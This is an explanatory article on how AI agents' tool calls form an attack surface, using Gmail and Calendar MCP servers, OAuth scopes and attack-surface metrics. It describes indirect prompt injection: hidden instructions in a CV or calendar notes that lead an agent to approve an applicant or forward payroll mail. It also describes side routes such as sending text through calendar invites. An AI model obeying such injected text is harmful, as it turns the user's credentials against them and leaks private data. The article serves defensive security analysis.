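# Tool calls as the attack surface of AI agents: how each application exposes many separate actions

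## What a tool call is and how an agent makes one

An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop, so that the model can act on outside systems through tools as well as write text. A tool is a named function, such as `send_message`, with a description and a list of arguments. A tool call is the model's structured request to run one tool with particular arguments. Without tools, a model can only recommend steps and, as Granados (2026) writes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, "you become its hands". The user has to open the calendar, find the event and write the email.

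When a user connects a mailbox to an agent, the model receives a list of separate actions (search, read, draft, send, label, delete), though the user probably thinks of them all as "email". The model can call any of these actions at any point in a task. In security, a system's attack surface is the set of ways an outsider can put data into it, get data out of it or make it act. Much of an agent's attack surface consists of the tools it can call and the text those tools return.

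### Ten tools and one request

A toolset is all the tools an agent can call in a given session. The toolset below is invented, but it resembles what mail and calendar products offer. It is small and stays the same, so it is easier to count and reason about than a real product's.

| Application | Tool | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mail | `search_threads` | Returns conversations that match a query, with senders, subjects and opening lines |
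| Mail | `get_thread` | Returns the full text of one conversation |
| Mail | `create_draft` | Saves a message without sending it |
| Mail | `send_message` | Sends a message to any address |
| Mail | `label_message` | Adds or removes a label |
| Mail | `delete_message` | Deletes a message |
| Calendar | `list_events` | Returns the events in a date range, with guests and notes |
| Calendar | `create_event` | Creates an event, with guests and notes |
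| Calendar | `update_event` | Changes an event's time, guests or notes |
| Calendar | `delete_event` | Deletes an event |

Suppose the user types: "Move my meeting with Ana to Thursday at three and tell her." The software around the model puts together one long input. It contains the developer's standing instructions, the definitions of all ten tools and the user's sentence. The definition of `update_event` might look like this, in JSON, a plain-text format for names and values:

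```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "description": "Change a calendar event. Omitted fields keep their values.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": { "type": "string", "description": "Identifier from list_events" },
      "start": { "type": "string", "description": "New start, e.g. 2026-12-10T15:00" },
      "guests": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } },
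      "notes": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["event_id"]
  }
}
```

The last part is the schema, which formally specifies the tool's arguments and their types. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* calls it `input_schema` and OpenAI's *Function calling* calls it `parameters`, but the content is much the same everywhere.

The model cannot move the meeting yet because it has no `event_id`, so it first calls `list_events` for the coming week. The software runs that call and gets back text such as `evt_417, "Budget review", Tue 8 Dec 10:00, guests: ana@example.com`. It adds this text to the conversation and sends everything to the model again: the instructions, the tool definitions, the user's sentence, the first call and its result. The model now has the `event_id` and calls `update_event`. The software runs that call, adds the confirmation and sends everything to the model again.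 This time the model calls `send_message` with Ana's address and a short note. On the fourth pass, it replies to the user in an ordinary sentence with no call, and the loop stops.

That request of a dozen words therefore took three tool calls and four passes through the model. Nobody fixed the number in advance. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the software repeats the cycle for as long as the model's response ends in a request for a tool. A model can also put several calls into one response. If the model had requested the calendar change and the email together, Ana might have received an email about a move that then failed.

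The model sees a tool's name, description and schema, and later the result, but as Anthropic notes, it never receives the code behind the tool. If the description is wrong, the model cannot tell from the definition. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `write_file` tool that writes the file but also sends a metrics module the size of what it wrote. The tool's description doesn't mention this second action.

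OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls conform reliably to the tool's schema, so a call should not omit `event_id` or contain a number where the schema requires text. Strict mode does not check whether the values are the right ones. If the calendar also holds an `evt_418`, a call that moves that meeting by mistake still conforms to the schema.

### The model proposes, other software executes

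A model makes a tool call by producing text in an agreed structure. A separate program reads that text, looks up the tool and runs it. In Anthropic's words, "The model never runs anything on its own". For most purposes it is fine to say that the agent "sent an email", though this program did the sending. Adam and colleagues call it the interpreter and stress that it is a regular, deterministic program, which does the same thing whenever it is given the same call.

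Ordinary code can always refuse the model's call, change it or ask the user before it takes effect. The software's developer decides whether to add any of these steps, and a basic agent loop without them runs every call the model requests.

Who controls that point also varies. For most tools, it is the application's developer. For a few, such as web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the code on its own machines. The model still executes nothing itself, but Anthropic usually reports the call to the developer's program only after the call has finished, so the developer can't inspect a search before it runs.

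### The Model Context Protocol

At first, developers wrote each tool by hand for each application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard that lets the maker of a mail service, for instance, publish its tools once for any agent to use. The current version of the specification, 2026-07-28, is named for its release date (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The next version should follow on 30 March 2027, according to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026). Developers download MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month.

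Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as a desktop assistant or a coding agent. It keeps the conversation, coordinates the model and handles the user's decisions about access. Each client runs inside the host and communicates with one server, so a host with two servers runs two clients. A server is a program that offers an application's tools, and it may run on the user's machine or on the internet.

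The example would involve a mail server and a calendar server. By design, neither has access to the whole conversation or to the other server, so the calendar server never receives what the agent wrote to Ana. The model receives text from both, and anything that passes from the calendar to the mailbox goes through the model.

A client sends a `tools/list` message to ask a server which tools it offers, and the server replies with definitions like the one above. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows this list to change over time. It also allows, but does not require, servers to limit the list according to the permissions that come with the request, so that a user who has granted only read access sees only tools that read. Servers may also attach annotations, which are hints about a tool's behaviour that a client must not trust unless it trusts the server.

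The second message, `tools/call`, runs a tool. When the model asks for the calendar change, the client turns that request into this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "update_event",
    "arguments": {
      "event_id": "evt_417",
      "start": "2026-12-10T15:00"
    }
  }
}
```

A real request also carries metadata with the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The server replies with a result, usually text. It also returns failures inside the tool as results, with an error flag and a message such as "Invalid departure date: must be in the future", so the model can correct the problem before it tries again.

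The July version also dropped sessions. Previously, the client and server opened with a handshake, and the server could link later requests to it. Now each request is independent. A server that needs to link one call to the next has to issue an identifier, which the model passes back as an argument. When the mail server in the example receives a `send_message` call, the protocol includes no information about what the agent read just before or why it is writing to this address.

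### Whose permission the call uses

The call to the mail service needs credentials, which come from the user. The program usually gets them through OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" pages. The user signs in and approves one or more scopes, and the program receives an access token, a string that it attaches to each later request as proof of that approval. A scope is a permission that often covers several operations, where an operation is one distinct effect in the application.

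Scopes and tools do not correspond one to one. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, any one of six scopes is enough to call `list_drafts`, a tool on Google's server for Gmail. The six range from a narrow scope for reading drafts to one for the whole mailbox, and they include `gmail.modify`. A user who granted `gmail.modify` so that an agent could tidy up labels has also let it read every unsent draft, perhaps without thinking of drafts.

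The client software puts the access token in a header, separate from the arguments, so the model doesn't need to see it. The service checks whether the token's owner is allowed to take the action, but has no field for whether the owner wanted it done. In August 2026, the Model Context Protocol's *MCP roadmap* described the standard's authorization as "built around a person approving access in a browser". It listed a standard way for servers to recognise agents with their own identities among the work still to be done. Until then, an agent working in someone's mailbox mostly appears to the mail service as that person.

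### Why the model can mistake data for instructions

All of the model's input reaches it as text. OpenAI says it inserts tool definitions into the system message, the part of the input that holds the developer's instructions, where they take up space like any other text. Tool results are typically strings too. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the software returns a weather report in a message with the role "user", the same role that carries the user's own question. A label marks the report as a tool result, but the label and everything in the report are both part of the model's input.

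Older software separates instructions from data more firmly. A database can accept a query with blanks in it and treat whatever fills them as data, even if it contains commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C argues that language models have no equivalent. Inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", where a token is a fragment of text, not an access token. Developers can mark which parts of the input are data, and can train a model to give the user's instructions priority. Both methods make the model less likely to obey the wrong text, but neither creates a boundary that the software enforces.

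Prompt injection exploits this weakness. The term dates from 2022 and people use it in more than one sense. Here it means text in material the agent reads that is written to make it follow an outsider's instructions. Security writers often call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never touches the AI system. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. In the calendar example, an attacker could hide such a line in an event's notes, since anyone who can send the user an invitation can write them and `list_events` returns them along with the times. If the notes contain an instruction to forward the latest payroll thread to some address, and the model follows it, the software runs the resulting calls with the user's token. The mail service receives a valid request, even though nobody has stolen a password.

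Because of how the models work, David C doubts that anyone will ever fully eliminate prompt injection. One still has to measure how often attacks on a given agent succeed.

This kind of failure is much older than language models. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there (a program that translates source code) had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing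 records were lost.

Every part of that system did what its authors meant it to do. The trouble, on Hardy's account, was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not indicate which one it was using. An agent is in a similar position when it holds the user's token and reads a stranger's email. (MCP's own documentation also uses the phrase more narrowly. In Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* it refers to an attack in which a malicious client gets authorization through an intermediary server without the user's proper consent.)

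Hardy's remedy was to have the user give the compiler a capability instead of a file name. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass on. The same idea can restrict what an agent's calls can reach, but it does not help the model identify whose instruction it is reading, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The post advises developers to assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. With the ten tools above, that includes sending the contents of any message in the mailbox to any address and then deleting the original.

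## How one application becomes many tools: Gmail and a calendar

Google runs its own MCP server for Gmail. In June 2026 it offered ten tools, none of which could send a message. Google's *MCP Reference* describes them roughly like this:

| Tool | What it reads or changes |
|---|---|
| `search_threads` | Reads conversations that match a query: senders, recipients, subjects and a snippet of each message |
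| `get_thread` | Reads one conversation, with the full text of its messages |
| `list_drafts` | Reads the user's unsent drafts |
| `list_labels` | Reads the user's own labels and their identifiers |
| `create_draft` | Saves a new draft |
| `create_label` | Creates a label |
| `label_message` | Adds labels to one message |
| `unlabel_message` | Removes labels from one message |
| `label_thread` | Adds labels to a whole conversation |
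| `unlabel_thread` | Removes labels from a whole conversation |

Four of these tools only read, and the other six change something in the mailbox. Five of the ten need an identifier from another tool, as `update_event` did, so an agent that could label messages but not read them couldn't find the right ones.

A tool's arguments also affect how much it does. By default, `list_drafts` returns the full content of every draft it finds, but the agent can ask it to leave out what Google calls "sensitive content like subject and body". `create_draft` can start a new email, or a reply if the agent supplies the identifier of an existing message. It cannot yet attach files. A single call to `label_thread` labels every message now in the conversation and any that arrive later.

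### What changed in November 2026

Google's *Gmail API release notes* date the Gmail server's developer preview to 22 April 2026. Google (2026) planned to roll out MCP access to Workspace, its set of office applications, gradually from 1 May. On 24 November, it made the servers generally available for eight applications: Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) announced this release and a command-line program that gives agents in a developer's terminal access to the same applications.

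The list of Gmail tools has grown since June, from ten to at least fifteen. It now includes `get_message`, which Google recommends for fetching a single email the agent has already identified. The description of `label_message` directs agents to two other new tools, `trash_message` and `mark_message_spam`, and the description of `label_thread` mentions their counterparts for whole conversations, `trash_thread` and `mark_thread_spam`.

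On 27 November, Kowalski (2026) reported in *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* on new tools for sending, replying to and forwarding messages, plus four mailbox tools, probably the ones for Trash and spam.

Most developers cannot use all seven, however. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, had looked at the same server a day earlier and found that it could not send, reply to or forward email, or edit an existing draft. Tools for these actions exist, but they "require partner access and aren't generally available", according to Google's quota page, which Smith quotes. Google has not said who qualifies as a partner or when everyone else will get the tools. The two reports are compatible, since Google can document a tool before most developers can call it.

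Because of this restriction, as Smith points out, an agent that drafts a reply cannot revise it after the user comments. It has to create a second draft and leave the first one in the mailbox, where the user could send it by mistake.

Some agents do send mail through Gmail. Anthropic added sending to Claude's Gmail connection in August (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail and Drive*). Before that, Claude could summarise messages but not respond to them. Smith takes the connection as a sign that partners get more than the public server offers, because Anthropic advertises sending, replying and forwarding, which the public server lacks. That is a reasonable guess, though the features alone don't prove which route Anthropic's calls take. One agent connected to Gmail may send email while another leaves drafts, even if the user granted both the same permissions.

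The toolset can also change after the user has connected the account. Google presents this as an advantage: agents that fetch the list of tools when they run "automatically benefit from ongoing improvements". If Google opened the sending tools to everyone, an agent built this way could find `send` in its list the next day without its developer having changed a line of code. Whether it could use the tool would then depend on the user's permissions and on any filter the developer had put in between. (Google's terms will also require agents to use these servers from February 2027.)

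### Google's Calendar server

The Calendar server covers more of its application's features. According to Smith, it can list, search, create, update and delete events, suggest meeting times and respond to invitations. It cannot create a new calendar, share one or change its settings.

The functions that find events, list events or suggest times don't change anything. The rest write to the calendar, often affecting other people. Only the mailbox's owner sees a label that an agent adds to an email, but the organiser sees when it declines an invitation, and guests may turn up at the wrong time if it moves a meeting.

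Whether creating an event also emails the guests depends on how the tool uses Google's calendar interface. The general-purpose interface has an argument called `sendUpdates`, which a program can set to notify all guests, only guests who don't use Google Calendar, or nobody, though Google warns that some emails may still go out. Someone who builds a `create_event` tool on this interface can let the model choose the setting, fix it in the code or overlook it, and the tool's name will be the same in each case.

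Removing `send_message` from the ten-tool example may not stop the agent from sending text to other people. If the agent keeps `create_event` and the calendar notifies guests, it can still send a paragraph to any address by inviting that address to an event and putting the paragraph in the notes. Even without an email, the event may appear in the guest's calendar.

Google's setup guide for Calendar lists three read-only scopes for developers to request, one each for the list of calendars, free and busy times, and events. A token with only those scopes should let an agent read the calendar, but the service should refuse a call that creates an event. To use the tools that write to the calendar, the developer has to ask the user for more permissions.

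### The same mailbox through other servers

Other companies and volunteers have written their own servers on top of Gmail's ordinary interface, and these divide Gmail into tools very differently than Google does.

*Codex Tool Reference* (2026) records the tools available to OpenAI's agent Codex in one session on 31 August 2026. The agent had 232 tools, including 21 for Gmail and 15 for Google Calendar. Another 89 were for GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and 11 were listed under "Pets". A user who asked the agent to move a meeting would have relied on it to choose from all 232.

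A community server called gmail-mcp goes further with Gmail alone, and Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists at least forty tools for it. Many correspond to settings that few users open. `update_vacation` changes the automatic reply, `update_send_as` changes an address the user can send from, and `remove_delegate` removes another person's access to the mailbox. `update_auto_forwarding` could have the longest-lasting effect, because a forwarding rule keeps copying new mail to another address after the agent has finished its task.

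A tool can appear in the list without working. Google accepts changes to automatic forwarding through its interface only from service accounts that an organisation's administrator has authorised for the whole domain. On an ordinary personal account, `update_auto_forwarding` would still be in the agent's list, but calling it would return an error.

Another community server, workspace-mcp, offers over a hundred tools across Google's services, but lets the person who starts it choose how many to load. TypingMind lists three tiers: "core" has the essential tools, "extended" adds management tools, and "complete" has everything. The user can also load only certain services, such as Gmail and Calendar. The application is the same in every tier, and users may have the same idea of what they have connected whichever tier they choose.

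### Choices the designer makes

These servers differ most in how much each tool does. Google and gmail-mcp mostly give each action its own tool. Metorial, a company that connects agents to applications, offers a few broad tools instead. Its "Modify Message" can change a message's labels, move it to Trash, restore it or permanently delete it. "Manage Draft" creates, updates, lists, reads, deletes and sends drafts. The agent selects the action with an argument.

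Every tool definition takes up part of the model's input, and a model with many similar tools has more chances to choose the wrong one. Google advises developers that a smaller group of tools can improve an agent's performance. Broad tools keep the list short, but their names are less informative. A developer who wants an agent to save drafts and never send them can leave `send_message` out of the ten-tool example. With "Manage Draft", saving and sending share a name, so the developer would need to add a check on the arguments or change the server.

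Batches involve a similar trade-off. Arcade, another vendor, lets an agent add or remove labels on up to 50 messages or conversations in one call. This saves up to 49 passes through the model when someone is tidying a mailbox, but one wrong search result or misunderstood request can affect up to 50 conversations before the model receives any feedback. Metorial's "Modify Message" also takes batches, and it could permanently delete every message in one.

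A designer also has to decide whether an agent may finish an action or only prepare it. Google's public Gmail server lets an agent draft an email, but a person has to press "send". Arcade provides tools for sending new messages, replies and forwards, and for attaching local files. Claude's connection can also send email, although Gangwar notes that users can have it hold an email for review. Even when the agent only writes drafts, a user in a hurry may send a well-written one without checking the recipients, which the agent also filled in.

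These decisions affect which Gmail operations the model can request and how many things one request can alter, but not what Gmail itself can do.

### Names that hide what a tool does

Gmail labels can be less harmless than the word suggests. Some are coloured tags that the user made up, while others record that a message is unread or belongs in the inbox, Trash or spam folder.

In June, Google told agents that they could use these system labels, including `TRASH` and `SPAM`, by name with the labelling tools. According to that description, an agent could delete an email by using `label_message` to add the label `TRASH`, even though none of the ten tools has a name that suggests deletion.

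The current documentation is less clear. Google now directs agents to use `trash_message` to move messages to the trash, but it doesn't say that `label_message` rejects `TRASH`. The description of `list_labels` lists only `DRAFT` and `SENT` as labels that can't be set, so the old method may still work. A developer who withholds `trash_message` to prevent deletions should test whether `label_message` can still apply `TRASH`.

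The tool that removes labels has similar effects. Google lists `INBOX`, `TRASH` and `SPAM` among the labels that `unlabel_message` can remove. Removing `INBOX` archives a message, which takes it out of the inbox without deleting it. According to Glama, at least one community server's labelling tool gives archiving and deleting as example uses. Adding the label for Gmail's "Promotions" tab to a message also automatically removes it from the "Primary" tab, where the user might have seen it.

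"Delete" is just as loose a term, since it can mean moving a message to Trash or erasing it permanently. Gmail normally keeps messages in Trash for 30 days, so a user who notices in time can recover them. Veryfront, which also connects agents to Gmail, offers only the reversible kind of deletion, while Metorial offers both through one tool. Composio, a catalogue of tools for agents, has a tool that permanently deletes a draft "with no recovery possible". Its description instructs the model to get the user's explicit confirmation before calling it, but that instruction alone doesn't stop the server from running a call the model makes without asking.

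Tool names in the same catalogue can also be misleading. A preview version of Composio's documentation lists a tool called `GMAIL_CREATE_PROMPT_POST`. According to its description, the tool sends a prompt to the "Sanity Content Agent", a different AI system, and has nothing to do with Gmail. This looks like a filing error, but an agent that chose tools by name, or a person who allowed everything beginning with `GMAIL_`, would have included a tool that passes text to another company's software.

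Google Docs has the opposite problem, because one general name covers many actions. Smith reports that the Docs server lets an agent edit through "any `batchUpdate` request". A Docs `batchUpdate` is a list of edits that Google applies together. If one edit is invalid, none of them takes effect. There are more than thirty types of edit, including inserting text, deleting a range, replacing a phrase throughout the document, adding a table and creating a footer. One call can combine any number of these types.

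An agent could use such a call to correct a spelling mistake or to delete all the text in a contract. Some edits also trigger requests to outside servers. To insert a picture, a program supplies a web address and Google fetches the image from it, so the owner of that address can see the request. If the address contains words from the document, the owner receives those too. Someone reviewing a tool called "edit document" would probably not think of this.

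### Tools, operations and scopes

People often confuse three ways of counting an agent's access to an application: by tools, by operations (distinct effects) and by scopes (permissions from the user).

In the ten-tool example, the six mail tools cover seven operations on a coarse count, because `label_message` both adds and removes labels. The four calendar tools cover six, because `update_event` can change the time, the guests or the notes. That makes thirteen operations from ten tools. If `label_message` accepts system labels, the total is higher, because the agent can also archive a message, mark it as spam or mark it unread. The user could have approved all of this with two scopes, one for mail and one for calendar events.

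There is no official way to count operations. To a programmer, adding a star and adding a "Tax" label are the same operation because both add a label, and moving a message to Trash may be the same operation too. A user would see moving a message to Trash as different. A useful count separates two effects whenever somebody would want to allow one and forbid the other.

Scopes follow Google's divisions. Here is what the main Gmail scopes permit through its ordinary interface:

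| Operation | `gmail.readonly` | `gmail.compose` | `gmail.send` | `gmail.modify` | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read drafts | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write and edit drafts | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send mail | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label, archive or move to Trash | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Permanently delete received mail | No | No | No | No | Yes |

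No scope in the table allows a program to write drafts without also allowing it to send mail. Google's setup guide asks developers to request `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose` for the Gmail server, so a user who approves both has authorised sending. The agent still can't send mail, because the public server has no tool for it, but other software with the same token could do so by calling Gmail's ordinary interface directly.

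The two scopes in the guide also don't cover some tools on the list. Neither lets a program label received mail, so `label_message` would need a broader scope such as `gmail.modify`, which also permits sending mail and moving messages to Trash. Veryfront requests `gmail.modify` for everything it does with Gmail, from reading to reversible deletion. It doesn't offer permanent deletion, which that scope doesn't allow.

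Google also offers narrower scopes. `gmail.send` lets a program send email without reading any, which suits a service that emails receipts. `gmail.metadata`, available since 2016, covers labels and email headers but not message text or attachments. An agent with only that scope could tell the user who had written and when, but couldn't summarise their messages.

A tool's name doesn't show which scope it needs. The example toolset's `delete_message`, described as "Deletes a message", needs only `gmail.modify` if it moves messages to Trash, but it needs full access if it deletes them permanently. The model would be given the same name and description in either case.

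Counting tools can also understate what an agent can do. An agent that uses Google's command-line program may need just one tool, a terminal, to reach all the Workspace operations the program supports. Its toolset would look much smaller than the one in the table of Gmail tools, though the agent could do more.

### What 177,000 tools show

Most of this detail comes from a handful of servers for one company's products. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, examined the public supply of tools as a whole. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had created between November 2024 and February 2026, drawn from MCP servers on GitHub and on Smithery, a directory of such servers.

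An automated process sorted the tools by their direct effect. Perception tools access and read data, reasoning tools analyse data or ideas, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Stein separately classified each tool as narrow (such as one that transfers a particular cryptocurrency) or general (such as one that controls a web browser). To judge the stakes, the study matched tools to occupations in O\*NET, an American database of jobs, and used the database's ratings of how much the decisions in each occupation matter.

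Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period. Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a computer or a browser. Software development made up 67% of all tools and 90% of server downloads, so email and calendar tools were evidently a small part of the rise.

Stein measured use by downloads. Download figures were available for 3,854 servers from two large public libraries of software packages. Those servers contained 42,498 tools, about eleven each, so the trend rests on roughly a quarter of the collection. Stein could not observe whether anybody called a tool after downloading it. People download a whole server at a time, so someone who installs a mail server only to search old messages presumably adds to the figures for its sending tools too. Google runs its Gmail server on its own machines, so nobody downloads it.

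The rise is probably too large for these problems to explain. It is good evidence that developers increasingly install tools that let agents change things. But it doesn't show that 65% of agents' calls are actions, because an agent may well read twenty messages for every one it sends.

The classes are also broad. Under Stein's definitions, six of the ten tools on Google's June list would be action tools because they change the mailbox, even though that server couldn't send email. Creating a label and forwarding payroll records to a stranger would both count as actions, although the stakes ratings separate some of these cases. Stein's example of high-stakes action tools with users around the world was google_workspace_mcp, the most used server in that group, which can send emails and manage permissions in Google's applications.

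Public servers can be an early sign of what larger companies will offer. Stein found an unofficial Google Calendar server published on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a Google Calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. The share of new servers that developers built with AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. When an agent can write a server in an afternoon, a developer has little reason to leave out the tools for delegates, forwarding rules and vacation replies, whether or not anyone has asked for them.

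## What attack surface means for an agent, and what a count of tools measures

A server with forty Gmail tools may well be riskier than one with ten, but the number of tools doesn't show by how much, and sometimes the server with more tools is safer. Security researchers had the same difficulty with operating systems in the early 2000s, and their attempts at measurement shaped the idea of an attack surface.

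### Where the idea comes from

In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing judged a program's security by counting the opportunities for attack. They argued that the common method, counting known bugs, misses the bugs nobody has found and treats a harmless bug like a disastrous one. Howard, who worked at Microsoft, had already listed 17 kinds of opportunity for Windows, such as network connections on which a program is listening, guest accounts, and files that anyone may change, and the paper added three more.

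Each opportunity has a weight. An open network connection scores 1.0, while a background service scores 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and another 0.9 if it runs with administrator rights. Windows NT 4.0 with its web server scored 598.3 in its default setup and 395.4 after an administrator worked through a security checklist. The Code Red worm did not affect machines locked down in this way, which fits the lower score.

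Windows 2000 came with its web server switched on. Many people whose machines were infected by the Code Red or Nimda worms didn't know they were running a web server, including one of the paper's authors. Similarly, a user who connects "email" to an agent may not realize that this includes a tool for forwarding rules.

Howard and colleagues note that two systems can have the same total score and still be open to quite different attacks, for example when one has many opportunities of one sort and none of another, and the second has the reverse. The score is for comparing versions or configurations of the same system, and they advise against using it to compare Windows with Linux.

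*An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2005) developed this into a more general measure, and *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) replaced it with a fuller version, in which the attack surface has three parts. Methods are the functions that receive data from outside the system (entry points) or send data out (exit points). Channels are the connections an attacker can use to reach the system, such as a network port. Data means stored items, usually files, that both the attacker and the system can use.

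The 2007 paper calls it "naive" to simply count these resources, because some are much more useful to an attacker than others. It weights each one with a ratio:

```
contribution = damage potential / effort needed to gain access
```

A function's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and effort depends on the access rights an attacker must first obtain. A function that runs as root, the most powerful account on a Unix machine, has a damage value of 5. If anyone can reach it without logging in, the effort is 1 and it contributes 5. If the attacker needs an ordinary login, the effort is 3 and it contributes 5/3, or about 1.7.

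Manadhata and colleagues compared two open-source mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, adding up methods, channels and data separately. By the counts in their table, Courier had 229 entry and exit points and Cyrus had 147. When weighted, Courier's methods come to about 474 and Cyrus's to 384. (The paper gives 522 for Courier, but its own figures add up to 474. Courier's total is larger either way.) Cyrus scored worse on channels, 3.25 to 2.25, because it opened an extra port for editing mail filters. Which server is safer therefore depends on which attacks the person choosing is most concerned about.

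The paper describes the weights as subjective and reports results for different choices of them. For the mail servers, almost no choice changed which one had the larger total for methods, because the counts were far apart. The order was less stable for two file-transfer programs that had 107 and 109 entry and exit points. One set of weights gave ProFTPD 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6, while another reversed the order, with 1,785.3 and 1,672.1. A count is therefore useful when the difference is large and the things counted are alike, but when two systems have similar counts, the ranking depends on the weights.

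### From mail servers to agents

An agent's tools correspond to the methods. Three of the ten tools in the example, `search_threads`, `get_thread` and `list_events`, are entry points because their results can contain text written by an outsider. `send_message` is an exit point because the agent can use it to send text of its choosing to a third party. `create_event` and `update_event` are also exit points if guests can see the notes. The other four tools are neither, though they can still do damage.

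In the older model, the attacker calls the functions directly. An outsider usually can't call an agent's tools, but can write an email or invitation that the agent may act on. Getting that text into the mailbox takes about the same effort whether the aim is to add a label or to forward the payroll. So in a rough measure of an agent's tools, effort hardly varies, and the tools differ mainly in damage potential.

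Tools are also only one of the three parts of the attack surface, along with channels and data. The channels include the connections to the mail and calendar servers, and the data includes every email, every event and any notes the agent keeps between sessions. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of the attack surface of agents, also covers the documents an agent searches, messages from other agents, access tokens with too many permissions, and the outside software the system depends on. An agent whose only tool reads a folder that anyone can upload to still has a lot of untrusted data.

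### Vulnerability, privilege and excessive agency

A vulnerability is an error or weakness, which Howard and colleagues model as a gap between what a system does and what its makers intended. `send_message` is part of the attack surface even when it works perfectly. If the mail server failed to check whose mailbox a token belonged to, that would be a vulnerability, but fixing it would not change the list of tools. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite a study that found 19 flaws in 11 software frameworks, each of which could let an attacker run code. Manadhata and colleagues write that a large attack surface probably lets an attacker exploit existing vulnerabilities with less effort and do more damage, but they stress that it does not imply many vulnerabilities.

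This matters more for agents than for most software because the model in any agent cannot reliably separate instructions from data. The developer can't fix that weakness, but can usually change what the model has access to.

Privilege is what the agent's credentials allow, which can differ from what its tools offer. A token may permit sending mail when the server has no tool for it, and the forwarding tool returns an error on a personal account because the account lacks permission. The agent can take only the actions that both its credentials and its tools allow. Howard and colleagues treat tighter access rights as a case of least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its present task needs.

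"Excessive agency" comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets a system take damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model go wrong. It has three usual causes:

- Excessive functionality: the agent has tools its job doesn't require. OWASP's example is an assistant that only has to summarise email but uses an extension that can also send it.
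- Excessive permissions: the credentials allow more than the job requires, as when a tool that only reads a database connects with an account that can also delete records.
- Excessive autonomy: the agent carries out high-impact actions, such as deleting documents, without anyone's approval.

Whether a tool counts as excessive functionality depends on the agent's task. `send_message` is part of the attack surface of every agent that has it. It is excessive for an agent that only summarises mail, but an agent that has to answer customers needs it.

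OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth to third place in its 2026 list of risks for applications built on language models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP (2026) tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents for this edition. Michael Bargury of Zenity, one of the project's supporters, says the experts' judgement and the incidents agree most clearly on excessive agency. This is evidence that the problem occurs in practice, but the ranking doesn't measure how much each extra tool contributes to it.

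### Weighing the ten tools

The table below gives each of the ten example tools a weight for the damage it could do. The weights are invented, and someone else might choose others.

| Tool | Outsider's text can come in | Agent's text can go out | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_threads` | Yes | No | 2 |
| `get_thread` | Yes | No | 2 |
| `create_draft` | No | No | 1 |
| `label_message` | No | No | 1 |
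| `send_message` | No | Yes | 5 |
| `delete_message` | No | No | 4 |
| `list_events` | Yes | No | 2 |
| `create_event` | No | If guests see the notes | 3 |
| `update_event` | No | If guests see the notes | 3 |
| `delete_event` | No | No | 3 |

The weights of the mail tools add up to 15 and those of the calendar tools to 11, for a total of 26. Removing either `send_message` or `create_draft` reduces the number of tools by 10%, but removing `send_message` reduces the total weight by 19% (5 out of 26), while removing `create_draft` reduces it by only 4%.

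That 19% depends on giving `send_message` a weight of 5. The weights of the other nine tools add up to 21, so if `send_message` has weight *w*, its share is *w* / (*w* + 21). A weight of 10 would make its share 32%. Someone who thought sending mail was as dangerous as all the other tools combined would give it a weight of 21, which would make its share 50%. `send_message` ranks first with any of these weights, so the ranking is more useful than the percentage.

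The sum also leaves out harm that requires combining tools, a flaw Howard and colleagues would recognise. An agent with only `search_threads`, `get_thread` and `create_draft` scores 5 and can read the whole mailbox, but it can't send anything out. An agent with only `send_message` also scores 5, and it can write to anyone without having access to the mailbox. An agent with all four tools scores 10, the total of the two, even though it can also read a private message and send it to a stranger, which neither of the others could do. Such combinations multiply as the toolset grows.

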